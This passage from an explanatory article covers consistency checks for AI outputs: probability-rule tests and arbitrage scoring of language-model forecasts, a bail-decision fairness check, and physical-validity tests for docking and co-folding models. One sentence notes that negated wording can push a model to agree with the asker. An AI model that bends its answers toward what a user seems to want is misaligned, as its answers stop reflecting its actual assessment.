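| Bayes' rule | 51 | The two products differ by more than 0.04 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 seems to do far worse on Bayes' rule than on the other rules, but part of the gap comes from the scoring. Suppose a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning the presidency and a 40% chance of winning the popular vote. It also puts the chance of winning the popular vote at 60% if the party wins the presidency, and the chance of winning the presidency at 90% if the party wins the popular vote. None of these numbers looks odd. Bayes' rule requires 0.5 × 0.6 to equal 0.4 × 0.9, and the products are 0.30 and 0.36. The researchers take the square root of the difference, which gives a score of about 0.24, a strong violation.

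The monotonicity score is much more lenient. If a model forecasts five sprint records and gets two neighbouring dates the wrong way round, the rank correlation is still 0.9 and the score is only 0.05. The forecasts still can't all be right unless officials annul a record for doping, so the 16.0% leaves out some clear errors.

Random variation explains only a small part of these results. In a control experiment, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo each question four times in the same words. About 6% of the sets of answers had a strong violation, compared with about 30% when the wording varied. In many of its largest negation errors, GPT-3.5-turbo overlooked the word "not", or reasoned correctly and then gave the probability of the opposite event.

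More recent models still make such errors when they answer each question separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with web search. For an event and its opposite, the root-mean-square gap between the sum of the two forecasts and 100% was about 22 percentage points. For sets of three or more events of which exactly one must happen, it was about 47 points.

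*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) seems to show the reverse, since most of the models it tested scored very well on two similar checks. One check requires a model to give bitcoin no higher a chance of ending 2026 above $220,000 than of ending it above $200,000. But both outcomes belong to a single forecasting event, and a model that considers them together can more easily give them consistent probabilities.

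### Bail decisions and worse criminal records

In law, people may disagree about the right decision and still agree on how two decisions should compare. For example, a suspect should never be more likely to get bail with a worse record. Fluri and colleagues tested this rule by asking GPT-3.5-turbo whether to release suspects on bail. They used the records of 1,560 real people, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. For each suspect, they wrote five versions with a worse record and five with a better one, using changes such as adding prior crimes or replacing a felony charge with a misdemeanour.

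In 78 of the 1,560 cases, or 5%, the model's decision moved in the wrong direction. This figure includes changes to or from "undecided", and the model switched between granting and refusing bail in only 10 cases. The researchers attribute the low rate to the small number of facts in each case, which let the model apply a simple rule. A consistent rule can still be a bad one, since a model that refused bail to everybody would pass this check every time.

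Earlier studies had asked whether the suspect would commit another crime within two years, but Fluri and colleagues noted that one more crime on a long record might lower that chance. They therefore asked about bail, where it is clearly unfair for a worse record to help the suspect. This constraint is a judgement about fairness, so it holds whether or not anyone can predict reoffending.

They also tested a smaller language model that predicts whether a case involves a human-rights violation. When they paraphrased one randomly chosen fact in a case, the prediction rarely changed, and it flipped only if the original prediction was close to 50%.

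### Ten rules for probabilities

Paleka and colleagues extended the forecasting checks to ten rules. In the table, F(P) is the forecast probability that P happens.

| Rule | Formula | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | Either an event happens or it doesn't. |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q), if P and Q are equivalent | Rewording a question does not change the answer. |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), if P implies Q | An event can't be likelier than something it guarantees. |
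| AndOr | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | Adding two chances counts the overlap twice. |
| And | max(F(P) + F(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ F(P and Q) ≤ min(F(P), F(Q)) | Two events together can't be likelier than either alone, and two likely events must overlap. |
| Or | max(F(P), F(Q)) ≤ F(P or Q) ≤ min(1, F(P) + F(Q)) | At least one of two events is as likely as the likelier one, and no likelier than their sum. |
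| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q and not P) | If either event happens, then P happens or Q happens without it. |
| Cond | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | For both to happen, P must happen and then Q must happen given P. |
| CondCond | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P and Q and R) | The same rule holds for a chain of three events. |
| ExpEvidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | A forecast equals the average of what it would become after learning whether Q happened. |

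The lower limit is the least obvious part of the And rule. If one event has a 70% chance and another has a 60% chance, the two chances add up to 130%. The chance that at least one happens can't exceed 100%, so the chance that both happen must be at least 30%.

"ExpEvidence" is short for expected evidence. If a forecaster knows that every possible piece of news would raise a forecast, the forecast is too low. It must equal the average of the forecasts that would follow each possible piece of news, weighted by how likely that news is.

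### One question and its relatives

One of the questions that Paleka and colleagues print comes from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Its title asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030. Below the title are detailed criteria, which require, among other things, that at least one person survive the landing and go outside. A second question is needed for most of the rules, and here it could be whether SpaceX will land an uncrewed ship on Mars by the same deadline. A model might give these answers, which are invented for illustration:

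| Question | Forecast |
|---|---|
| P: people land on Mars | 10% |
| Not P: no people land on Mars | 90% |
| Q: an uncrewed ship lands on Mars | 50% |
| P given Q: people land, if an uncrewed ship does | 18% |
| P given not Q: people land, if no uncrewed ship does | 2% |
| P and Q: both land | 9% |
| P or Q: at least one of them lands | 55% |

The first two forecasts add up to 100%, so the negation check passes. With Q as the condition, the Cond check also passes, because 50% times 18% is 9%. For ExpEvidence, the two possible updates average 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.10, which matches the forecast for P.

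The Or rule allows anything from 50% to 60% for the last question, so 55% passes. But the AndOr rule requires P and Q to have the same total as the two combined questions, and the totals are 60% and 64%. At least one of those four forecasts is wrong. If the other three are right, the last one should be 51%.

A real set takes more care to write, because the forecaster sees each question without the others. The combined question has to include every condition from both originals. "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a request to pick one, so Paleka and colleagues told GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that wrote their combined questions, to use wording such as "Will either of the following occur", followed by a labelled list. A program set the deadline of the combined question, for instance by taking the later of the two original dates.

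Some of their original questions came from forecasting sites, and language models wrote others from news articles. GPT-4o also wrote a set of questions on given topics that will resolve by 2028.

### Choosing the questions and verifying the links

Most pairs of forecasting questions are unrelated. The rules would still apply to them, since the chance of two events both happening can't exceed the chance of either. But models are rarely asked about SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice production, and an inconsistent answer may be weak evidence of how a model handles ordinary questions.

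Paleka and colleagues therefore asked a language model to give a reason why someone might want to know the answer to each combined question, then rate how sensible the combination was from 0 to 10. They told the model that a presidential election might affect economic growth the following year, so that pair is worth combining, but that hardly anyone would combine the election with the men's deadlift record. For each rule that needed more than one original question, they scored 2,000 combinations and kept the best 200.

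A second request to a language model then tested whether the link held. One rejected example says that if at least half the world's population lives in Asia by 2050, then Asia will have at least 3 billion people. This doesn't follow, because the first statement doesn't specify the world's population in 2050, though the conclusion seems safe given today's population. An accepted example defines an epidemic by its infection rate. If more than 15 people per 100,000 catch a disease, then more than 10 per 100,000 do.

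These judgements are harder than they look. The instructions tell the model to reject any link that needs an extra assumption, yet their first example of a valid link needs one. The example is that a computer able to receive emails must be connected to the internet, but an office network with its own mail server can deliver messages between its computers without an internet connection.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, to write the related questions and another language model to judge them. The judge accepted 1,580 of 1,581 negations and 1,562 of 1,587 chains in which each event implies the next. It accepted only 369 of 404 sets in which exactly one event must happen, which are harder to write because the events must cover every possibility without overlapping.

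The researchers then checked 50 approved examples of each kind by hand and found no mistakes. This is reassuring, but the samples are small. If 5.8% of the approved links were wrong, a sample of 50 would still contain no mistakes one time in twenty. Wrong links matter most when the model is very consistent, because real violations are then rare and even a few wrong links could produce a large share of the apparent ones.

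### Links that do not quite hold

The laws of probability are as strict as the laws of optics. A correct forecast must obey the negation rule, just as a point on a real shadow must line up with the light and the point on the object that cast it. The weak point is applying these rules to particular cases. In photo forensics, the analyst has to judge which point on an object cast a given point on the shadow. With questions in ordinary language, someone has to judge whether two sentences describe the same event, opposite events, or events where one implies the other.

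When a paraphrase changes a question's meaning, the cause is often a single word. Fluri and colleagues give an example of four questions about whether armed conflict between the United States and China will kill at least 100 people before 2050. Three refer to deaths, fatalities or lives lost, but the fourth refers to "casualties", which usually includes the wounded. A good forecaster should give the fourth version a higher probability, but the paraphrase check would count the difference as an error. The researchers filtered their paraphrases by hand and acknowledge that some unsound ones may remain.

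Cho and colleagues found many false alarms among their own results, and they conclude that false alarms remain unavoidable even when a language model does the rewriting.

A question and its negation must together cover every possible outcome. The negation of "more than half of the US Senate will be women" is "half or fewer will be". If someone writes "fewer than half" instead, neither question covers a Senate with exactly 50 women, and correct forecasts can add up to less than 100%. Forecasts of 45% each for a Republican and a Democratic president could also be right, because somebody else might win. But forecasts of 60% each would be inconsistent, because only one of them can win.

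Even the Mars question has a flaw of this kind. The deadline in its title is "before 2030", but a landing up to 31 December 2030 counts under its criteria. Suppose the true chance of a first landing is 2% before 2030 and 3% during 2030. A forecaster who follows the criteria should answer 5%. If the negated question has the title's deadline, the correct answer to it is 98%. The two answers add up to 103%, so a perfect forecaster would fail the check by 3 percentage points, which is the chance of a first landing in 2030.

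An overseer can often repair a doubtful link by weakening the constraint, just as an analyst draws a wedge when the exact shadow line is uncertain. Every death is a casualty, so the forecast for 100 casualties must be at least as high as the forecast for 100 deaths. For the Senate questions, the two forecasts must add up to no more than 100%. These constraints are sound, but they catch fewer errors than an equality would. Noticing that a link needs this repair is harder, because a loose paraphrase can look as good as an exact one.

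Asking a model for numbers makes its answers easy to compare, because comparing two probabilities takes only arithmetic. When the answers are text, someone also has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Terragni notes that the score used to measure their similarity then becomes part of the test, so a mistake in that score can also produce a false alarm.

Wording can also affect a model's answers when the logical link between questions is sound. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that adding a negation to a question can encourage a model to agree with the person asking. "Is it not correct that…?" sounds like a request for a yes, so the paper mostly uses more neutral pairs such as "Is it true that…?" and "Is it false that…?". A model that contradicts itself on the negated kind of question has still given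 at least one wrong answer, but the error may reflect a tendency to agree more than the model's view of the subject.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

So far we have assumed that each question has one correct answer, regardless of the model's output. This assumption fails when people act on the forecast. Suppose a widely trusted model forecasts the chance that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If the forecast is 10%, most customers stay calm and the chance really is 10%. But a forecast of 80% makes many of them panic, so the chance really is 80%.

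Researchers call these performative predictions. Let p be the announced forecast and g(p) the chance of a bank run once people have heard it. The forecast is a fixed point if it remains accurate after its announcement, meaning g(p) = p. The bank example has two fixed points, 0.1 and 0.8. If the model answers 10% to one wording and 80% to another, it fails the paraphrase check, although either answer would have been right if the bank's customers had heard only that one.

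A forecast can also prevent the event it predicts. If a model predicts a 90% chance that a factory will have a serious accident, the owners may close it and prevent the accident. Fluri and colleagues point out that the check itself can also change the result, because people who find a model inconsistent may not follow its recommendation. They leave this problem open, since they ask all the questions in parallel and don't account for several fixed points.

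An overseer can reduce the problem by stating in each question what people will have heard, for example by asking for the chance of a bank run if nobody publishes a forecast. Both wordings of the question then refer to the same situation, so the answers should match. The overseer can compare the answers before anyone acts on them, but this tests the model's consistency only for situations where its forecast is not published.

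## Scoring a violation and setting a threshold

Even a good model's forecasts are rarely perfectly consistent. If a model gives a candidate a 48% chance on one run and a 50% chance on the next, an overseer who counts every difference as a failure will fail the model. So the overseer needs to measure how large each violation is.

The simplest score is the size of the gap. For an event and its negation, Fluri and colleagues measured how far the sum of the two forecasts was from 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 get the same score as forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, because both sums are off by 0.1. But the first pair implies a 50% or 40% chance of the event, which is a modest disagreement. The second pair implies an 11% or 1% chance that the event will not happen, so a fair price for insurance against that outcome would be eleven times higher under one forecast than under the other.

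### The profit a trader can guarantee

Paleka and colleagues score a violation by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose a bookmaker buys and sells tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, and uses the model's forecasts as prices. If the price is 50 cents for an event and 60 cents for its negation, a trader can sell the bookmaker one ticket of each kind for a total of $1.10, pay out $1 on whichever ticket wins, and keep a profit of 10 cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

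If the bookmaker never changed the prices, the trader could repeat this indefinitely and make unlimited money from even a tiny inconsistency. Paleka and colleagues therefore use a logarithmic market maker, which adjusts its price as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p earns ln(p/p₀) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) dollars if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. One of these amounts is always negative, so a trader who trades in only one market risks a loss.

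Trading in two inconsistent markets need not be. Let a be the forecast for an event and b the forecast for its negation. The trader moves the first price to p and the second to 1 − p, and earns in total

ln(p/a) + ln(p/(1 − b)) if the event happens

ln((1 − p)/(1 − a)) + ln((1 − p)/b) if it does not

Raising p increases the first total and reduces the second, so the worse of the two is best when they are equal. That happens when

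p/(1 − p) = √[a(1 − b) / ((1 − a)b)]

Putting this p into either total gives the guaranteed profit:

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

With forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the two square roots are 0.4472 and 0.5477, and V is about 0.010. The trader moves the event's price from 0.5 to about 0.45 and the negation's price from 0.6 to about 0.55, and makes about one cent whether or not the event happens. If it happens, the trader loses 10.65 cents in the first market and gains 11.66 in the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 9.62 cents in the first and loses 8.61 in the second.

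Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 add up to 1.2, which is twice as far from 1, and give a profit of about 0.041, roughly four times as large. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is only 0.1 away from 1, but give a profit of about 0.057.

The same method works for the other rules. The trader looks for the prices with the best worst-case profit over every possible combination of outcomes. A bet on a conditional question pays nothing either way if the condition is not met. Most rules have no convenient formula, so a computer finds the answer numerically. All the scores are in the same unit, so an overseer can add them up across rules.

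A simpler way to keep the profit finite is to fix the prices and limit the size of the bet. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) allows the trader one share in total. With an event and its negation, the trader does best with half a share of each, which earns half the gap between the sum of the prices and 1. The profit is 0.05 for prices of 0.5 and 0.6, and also for 0.89 and 0.01, so this measure again treats the two pairs as equally bad.

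### Counting standard deviations

Paleka and colleagues also propose a frequentist metric. It is based on a hypothetical forecaster who has a perfect simulator of the world, runs it n times for each question, and reports how often the event happened. If the true chance is T, the reports scatter around T with variance T(1 − T)/n. Because each question gets its own runs, even this forecaster's reports for an event and its negation will not quite add up to one.

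The metric compares a model's gap with the gaps this forecaster would produce by luck. For negation it is

v = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001)

The model's own forecasts replace the unknown true chances, and the 0.001 prevents division by zero. Multiplying v by √n gives the number of standard deviations. Paleka and colleagues set n to 400 and count anything beyond 2.58 standard deviations as a violation. The imaginary forecaster would exceed that threshold about 1% of the time.

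| Event | Negation | Gap | Guaranteed profit | Standard deviations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.3 | Passes both |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 2.56 | Passes both |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 2.9 | Fails both |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.010 | 2.7 | Fails both |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.041 | 5.8 | Fails both |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 6.1 | Fails both |

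The two metrics agree here because Paleka and colleagues chose the second metric's settings to match the first on simple examples. The value of 400 determines how strict the test is and is not an estimate of how noisy any real model is.

### Choosing the threshold

Under the arbitrage metric, a set of forecasts fails if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01. This threshold is a convention, which Paleka and colleagues chose to match a forecaster who gives the Republicans and the Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning the US presidency. A model that gives a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next would allow a profit of only 0.0004, so it passes.

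The profit grows roughly with the square of the gap near even odds. Raising the threshold to 0.04 would allow gaps of almost 0.2, and lowering it to 0.0025 would allow only about 0.05. The same threshold is much stricter near certainty, so probabilities of 0.01 and 0.96 fail with a gap of only 0.03.

Under this strict scoring, rounding can count as a violation. Fluri and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 often answered in multiples of 5%. Suppose a model would put an event at 2.5% but rounds to 5% for the event and 100% for its negation. The guaranteed profit is about 0.051, five times the threshold. Answers of 50% and 55% also add up to 105%, but yield only 0.0025. An overseer who worries about rare disasters may want to flag the first pair, because the model has rounded a small risk down to zero in its second answer. For everyday questions, flagging that pair may be a false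 alarm.

The threshold can also change which model looks better. When Fluri and colleagues tested the chess engine Stockfish on forced moves, its rating changed by more than 0.05 in 11.1% of positions for the version with a neural network and 15.6% for the version with a hand-written formula. For changes above 0.25, the rates were 2.8% for the neural network and 1.7% for the formula. A single threshold would not show that the neural network made fewer errors overall but more large ones.

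The shadow test involves the same trade-off. The analyst builds the tolerance into the wedges and then allows no further error, whereas the forecasting check applies an exact rule and ignores small violation scores. Both tests therefore let through false answers as well as roughly right ones. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.59 pass even though they can't both be correct, just as the rotated apple passed because its wedge was wide. The analyst can draw a narrower wedge where the match is clear, but the forecasting threshold is 0.01 for every question.

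Forecasters can also give ranges, which work more like wedges. Fluri and colleagues describe a model that predicts a 100-metre record between 9.50 and 9.55 seconds in 2025 and between 9.45 and 9.58 in 2030. A lenient check would pass this forecast because the record could get faster within those ranges. But if the record is 9.55 or better in 2025, it can't be 9.58 in 2030. The researchers still found violations when they applied the lenient check to ranges from GPT-4's repeated answers.

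### Measured failure rates

In December 2024, Paleka and colleagues reported results for OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time. They tested each rule on 200 sets of questions derived from forecasting sites and 300 derived from news articles. The table shows the share of sets that failed:

| Rule | Arbitrage, sites | Arbitrage, news | Frequentist, sites | Frequentist, news |
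|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 61% | 56% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 61% | 56% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 29% | 19% |
| AndOr | 65% | 57% | 71% | 67% |
| And | 24% | 23% | 27% | 24% |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| But | 60% | 63% | 79% | 80% |
| Cond | 41% | 66% | 52% | 70% |
| CondCond | 30% | 54% | 45% | 71% |
| ExpEvidence | 47% | 45% | 69% | 63% |

Under the arbitrage threshold, o1-mini failed 18% to 66% of the sets, depending on the rule and the source of the questions. The two lowest rates are for Consequence and And. These rules only set limits, so errors that stay within the limits pass, but the Or rule also only sets limits and o1-mini failed it about half the time.

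The metrics nearly agree on negation, where their settings match, but not on every rule. On questions from forecasting sites, the failure rate for ExpEvidence is 47% under one metric and 69% under the other. Counting violations can also rank the rules differently from averaging their size. On the same questions, o1-mini failed the Or rule less often than negation, but the average guaranteed profit was higher for Or (0.11) than for negation (0.07). A few extreme answers can raise an average a lot, since the formula gives an infinite profit if a model puts both an event and its negation at 100%.

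The researchers also tested GPT-4o on questions that resolve by 2028. Its failure rates under the arbitrage threshold ranged from 7% for Consequence to 66% for Cond. Rules that involve more questions give the trader more markets to profit from. When the researchers scaled the profit by the number of questions, the failure rate for negation stayed at 49%, but the rate for ExpEvidence fell from 35% to 23%.

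Models look much more consistent on Prophet Arena, the forecasting benchmark that *LLM-as-a-Prophet* introduced in October 2025. One of its scores is the share of events in which the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to one, within a small tolerance that the definition doesn't specify. The 21 models and settings all scored between 0.993 and 0.996. The other score uses chains of outcomes in which each implies the next, and is the share of neighbouring pairs whose probabilities are in the right order. Scores ranged from 0.901 for Grok-3-Mini to 0.999 for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort.

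GPT-4o appears in both studies, which helps to explain the difference. It scored 0.930 on Prophet Arena's chains, so it put about 7% of the pairs in the wrong order. It also failed 7% of checks on the similar Consequence rule, although the questions and scoring differ. The results differ much more on sums, where GPT-4o failed 49% of the negation checks but only 0.6% of Prophet Arena's checks on exclusive outcomes.

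The main reason is probably that each Prophet Arena prompt covers all the outcomes of an event. For a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal, GPT-4o gave 70% to a Madrid win, 20% to a draw and 10% to an Al Hilal win, which add up to exactly 100%. The prompt also includes current market prices, which are nearly consistent. For this match they were 74%, 15% and 14%, which add up to 103%. In Paleka and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the model gets one question at a time and no prices.

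More recent measurements fit this explanation. In September 2026, Dragonevskiy reported that small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, made nearly consistent forecasts as long as the question format stayed the same. When the trader could bet across formats or on negations, the guaranteed profit reached 0.15 per unit staked. For an event and its negation, that would mean the two probabilities sum to a number that differs from 1 by 0.3. The worst results came from the largest model, on facts it was unsure of.

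Larger models can also be inconsistent. The GPT-5.1 forecaster in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* has a typical negation gap of about 22 percentage points, which guarantees a profit of at least 0.05, five times the threshold.

### Telling noise from contradiction

A violation may only mean that the model's answers vary from run to run. An overseer can test this by asking a question several times in the same words and scoring the answers as if the wordings had differed. Any violations in this test must come from run-to-run variation.

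Fluri and colleagues ran a control experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo for this purpose. The rate of strong violations was about 6% when the wording stayed the same and 30% when it varied, so noise could account for only about a fifth of the strong violations in the 2023 paraphrase test. The comparison is fair because both versions used four answers per question. The spread between the highest and lowest answer tends to grow with the number of answers, so repeating each question only twice would have underestimated the noise.

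The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. For each answer, they took the median of three runs at temperature 0 and the median of six at 0.5. The higher temperature lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's rate of strong paraphrase violations from 30.8% to 22.1%, but raised GPT-4's from 12.5% to 14.4%. If noise were the main cause of the violations, we would expect a clearer pattern.

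Averaging repeated answers reduces noise but doesn't remove real contradictions. Suppose a model's answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The sum of one forecast for an event and one for its negation then has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a sum 10 points away from 100% could easily be due to chance. If the overseer averages 25 independent answers to each question, the standard deviation of the sum falls to about 1.4 points, and chance no longer plausibly explains a 10-point gap.

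Fluri and colleagues would still count noise as inconsistency in high-stakes uses, because an answer that changes at random is unreliable whatever the cause. But the fix depends on the cause, since averaging only helps with noise.

Dragonevskiy shows how a model could contradict itself without any noise. Suppose its training text comes equally from two authors who disagree about a claim and prefer different styles. The style of a question is then a clue to which author would answer. A model that predicts the text perfectly might give the claim a 60% chance in one style and 40% in the other. A trader could buy a share at 40 cents, sell one at 60 cents and keep the 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. Repeating the question in the same style would not reveal the contradiction, because the model would give the same answer every time.

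## Checking outputs against physical law and arithmetic

The rules of probability can show that a model's forecasts conflict, but not that consistent forecasts are wrong. An overseer who also knows some chemistry or arithmetic can sometimes reject a single output. For example, a predicted molecule is wrong if two of its atoms are almost in the same place, and a reported average of whole numbers is wrong if no set of that size could produce it.

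### Testing predicted drug poses

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Docking programs predict the position and shape that a small molecule, the ligand, takes in the pocket. Chemists use this prediction, called a pose, to help decide which molecules could become drugs. Developers usually count a pose as accurate if the ligand's atoms are within 2 ångströms (Å) of their experimentally measured positions, on a root-mean-square average. For scale, a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

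Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, showed that a pose can meet this standard and still be physically impossible. Their software, also named PoseBusters, applies these tests:

| Test | What a valid pose must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Readable chemistry | Standard software can load the molecule, and every atom has a permissible set of bonds. |
| Identity | The atoms and bonds are those of the ligand that the user supplied. |
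| Chirality | Every left- or right-handed arrangement of atoms matches the one specified. |
| Double bonds | The groups at the two ends of a double bond are on the specified sides. |
| Bond lengths and angles | They are at most 25% outside the range that chemistry allows. |
| Flatness | The atoms of an aromatic ring, or around a carbon–carbon double bond, are within 0.25 Å of a shared plane. |
| Internal clashes | Atoms without a bond between them are at least 70% of the minimum allowed distance apart. |
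| Strain | The ligand's energy is at most 100 times the average for 50 relaxed shapes of the same molecule. |
| Distance | The ligand's atoms are farther from the protein's atoms than 75% of the sum of their radii. |
| Overlap | Less than 7.5% of the ligand's volume overlaps the protein. |

The last two tests also cover cofactors, which are other molecules or metal ions in the protein. None of the tests requires knowing the correct pose. They use the ligand's chemical structure, which the user supplied, and general facts about atoms. *EasyDock 1.3* (2026) describes a docking pipeline that runs PoseBusters without an experimental structure and stores a pass or fail for every pose, so a chemist can filter a large database in one step.

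The tolerances are generous. A carbon–carbon bond of 1.5 Å could shrink to about 1.1 Å or stretch to about 1.9 Å and still pass. Two carbon atoms, each with a radius of about 1.7 Å, can come within 2.55 Å before the distance test fails. Buttenschoen and colleagues chose these limits so that nearly all experimental structures would pass. They note that an earlier study found clashes in 81 of 305 high-quality experimental structures, so a stricter rule would reject many correct answers. For strain, other researchers proposed a limit of 7 times the average energy, which about 5% of experimental ligands exceed. At a limit of 100 times the average, only one structure in each of their two test sets failed.

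The tests are still imperfect. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) points out that PoseBusters can report a bond between a ligand and a metal ion as a clash, because the test uses the radii of neutral atoms. The original suite also couldn't catch a ligand placed far from the protein, which would pass every clash test. The current version, described in *NextTopDocker* (2026), has 26 criteria, including a maximum distance between ligand and protein.

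### Accurate poses that fail

Buttenschoen and colleagues tested five deep-learning programs and two older ones, Gold and AutoDock Vina, on 85 well-known complexes, each a protein with its ligand. These are the results for five of the seven:

| Program | Accurate | Accurate and valid | Share of accurate poses that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock (deep learning) | 72% | 47% | 34% |
| TankBind (deep learning) | 59% | 5.9% | 90% |
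| Uni-Mol (deep learning) | 45% | 12% | 74% |
| Gold | 67% | 64% | 5% |
| AutoDock Vina | 58% | 56% | 2% |

DiffDock looks like the best program if accuracy is the only criterion, but it falls behind the older programs, Gold and Vina, when the poses must also be valid. The deep-learning programs failed in different ways. TankBind often got the handedness of the ligand wrong, Uni-Mol produced bonds of impossible length, and EquiBind pushed ligands into the protein. Gold and Vina rarely make such errors because they change the ligand's shape only by turning it around its rotatable bonds, and they penalise clashes while they search.

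The gap was wider on 308 newer complexes that none of the programs had trained on. According to *TEMPL*, DiffDock was accurate on 38% of them but both accurate and valid on 12%, so about two thirds of its accurate poses failed the validity checks.

The researchers easily repaired many of the invalid poses by using a standard physics program to relax each ligand inside its pocket. Bonds returned to normal lengths, rings flattened, and far more of the deep-learning poses passed. DiffDock still did worse than Gold and Vina, because relaxing a ligand rarely moves it to a different place.

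### Building the rules into the generator

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, predicts the protein and the ligand together, an approach known as co-folding. It is about 81% accurate on the PoseBusters complexes without any hint about the pocket, according to *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025). The model generates several candidate structures and ranks them, and for this benchmark its developers penalised wrong chirality and clashes in the ranking. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* reports that 4.4% of the results still had a chirality error, and some clashes remained.

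Ranking helps only if at least one candidate is valid. *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues, 2026) found that for 26% of 66 targets from a prediction contest, none of AlphaFold 3's five candidates was valid. The model also does poorly on some kinds of input, which an average can hide. In tests on non-standard amino acids, *HighRes_Builder* (2026) found that AlphaFold 3 produced the correct chirality only about 64% of the time. It turned right-handed amino acids into the left-handed form normal in proteins, even when the input specified the right-handed form.

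The Boltz models, openly available relatives of AlphaFold 3, correct the structure while they generate it. They start with atoms in random positions and remove the noise in small steps. With an option called steering, simple physical rules push clashing atoms apart and correct the ligand's geometry along the way. Cai, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *AtomSteer*, measured the effect on Boltz-2 with two sets of complexes:

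| | PoseBusters (301), unsteered | PoseBusters (301), steered | StereoBench (1,103), unsteered | StereoBench (1,103), steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 79.1% | 99.3% | 51.0% | 91.7% |
| Accurate | 83.7% | 84.1% | 63.2% | 64.5% |
| Valid and accurate | 66.1% | 83.4% | 35.7% | 59.7% |

Steering raised validity by 20 and 41 percentage points, but accuracy by only about one point or less. It is still useful because it makes far more of the accurate poses physically possible, so chemists can work with them. But it also makes inaccurate poses physically possible. If all three rows describe the same top-ranked poses, as they appear to, the share of StereoBench poses that were valid but inaccurate rose from 15.3% to 32.0%, so about twice as many wrong poses passed the check. A valid pose was accurate 70% of the time before steering and 65% afterwards, which made passing the check slightly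 weaker evidence of accuracy.

Steering also did little to improve properties its rules didn't cover. PoseBusters tests whether the groups on a double bond are on the correct sides, and nearly all the steered poses passed. Cai and colleagues also measured the exact angle of twist. Without steering, 59.6% of StereoBench ligands had every double bond within 10 degrees of the experimental angle, compared with 59.5% with steering. When they added a correction for the angle, the share rose to 79.1%.

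Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues explain that validity is much easier to fix than accuracy because nobody can calculate a pose's distance from the true one without an experiment. Atomic radii and the ligand's structure, however, are available while the model is running, so a program can find and correct every violation as it goes. Their method does this in the last 40 of 200 steps, when the model is changing the structure by only about 0.1 Å, and moves clashing atoms apart by at most 0.45 Å per step. On 164 complexes from the PoseBusters set, the share for which Boltz-2 produced at least one valid structure in five attempts rose from 50% to 100%. The share with at least one accurate ligand stayed at 62.1%, because the method improves the bonds of a ligand in the wrong pocket but doesn't move it to the right one.

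Steering occasionally makes a prediction worse. In one complex that Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues examined, the best of five unsteered poses was 1.37 Å from the true pose. With steering, the best was 11.16 Å away, though all five were valid and close together. An overseer who took this agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled. The complex was one of two examples chosen to illustrate the problem, and steering hardly changed average accuracy.

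Passing a validity check also gives little indication of whether an input resembles the model's training data. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four co-folding models on 2,600 complexes published after the models' training data ended. Predictions were less accurate for complexes that were less similar to the training data. But among the accurate predictions, about 67% were valid for unfamiliar complexes and 72% for familiar ones, a difference within the margin of error. Adding steering to Boltz-1 raised validity but did not raise the success rate on either familiar or unfamiliar complexes.

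### Destroying the pocket

A model could produce valid, accurate poses because it has learned how atoms attract and repel each other, or because it has memorized where similar ligands sit. Masters and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations with a form of metamorphic testing. They changed the input in ways that should drive the ligand out of its pocket and checked whether the prediction changed.

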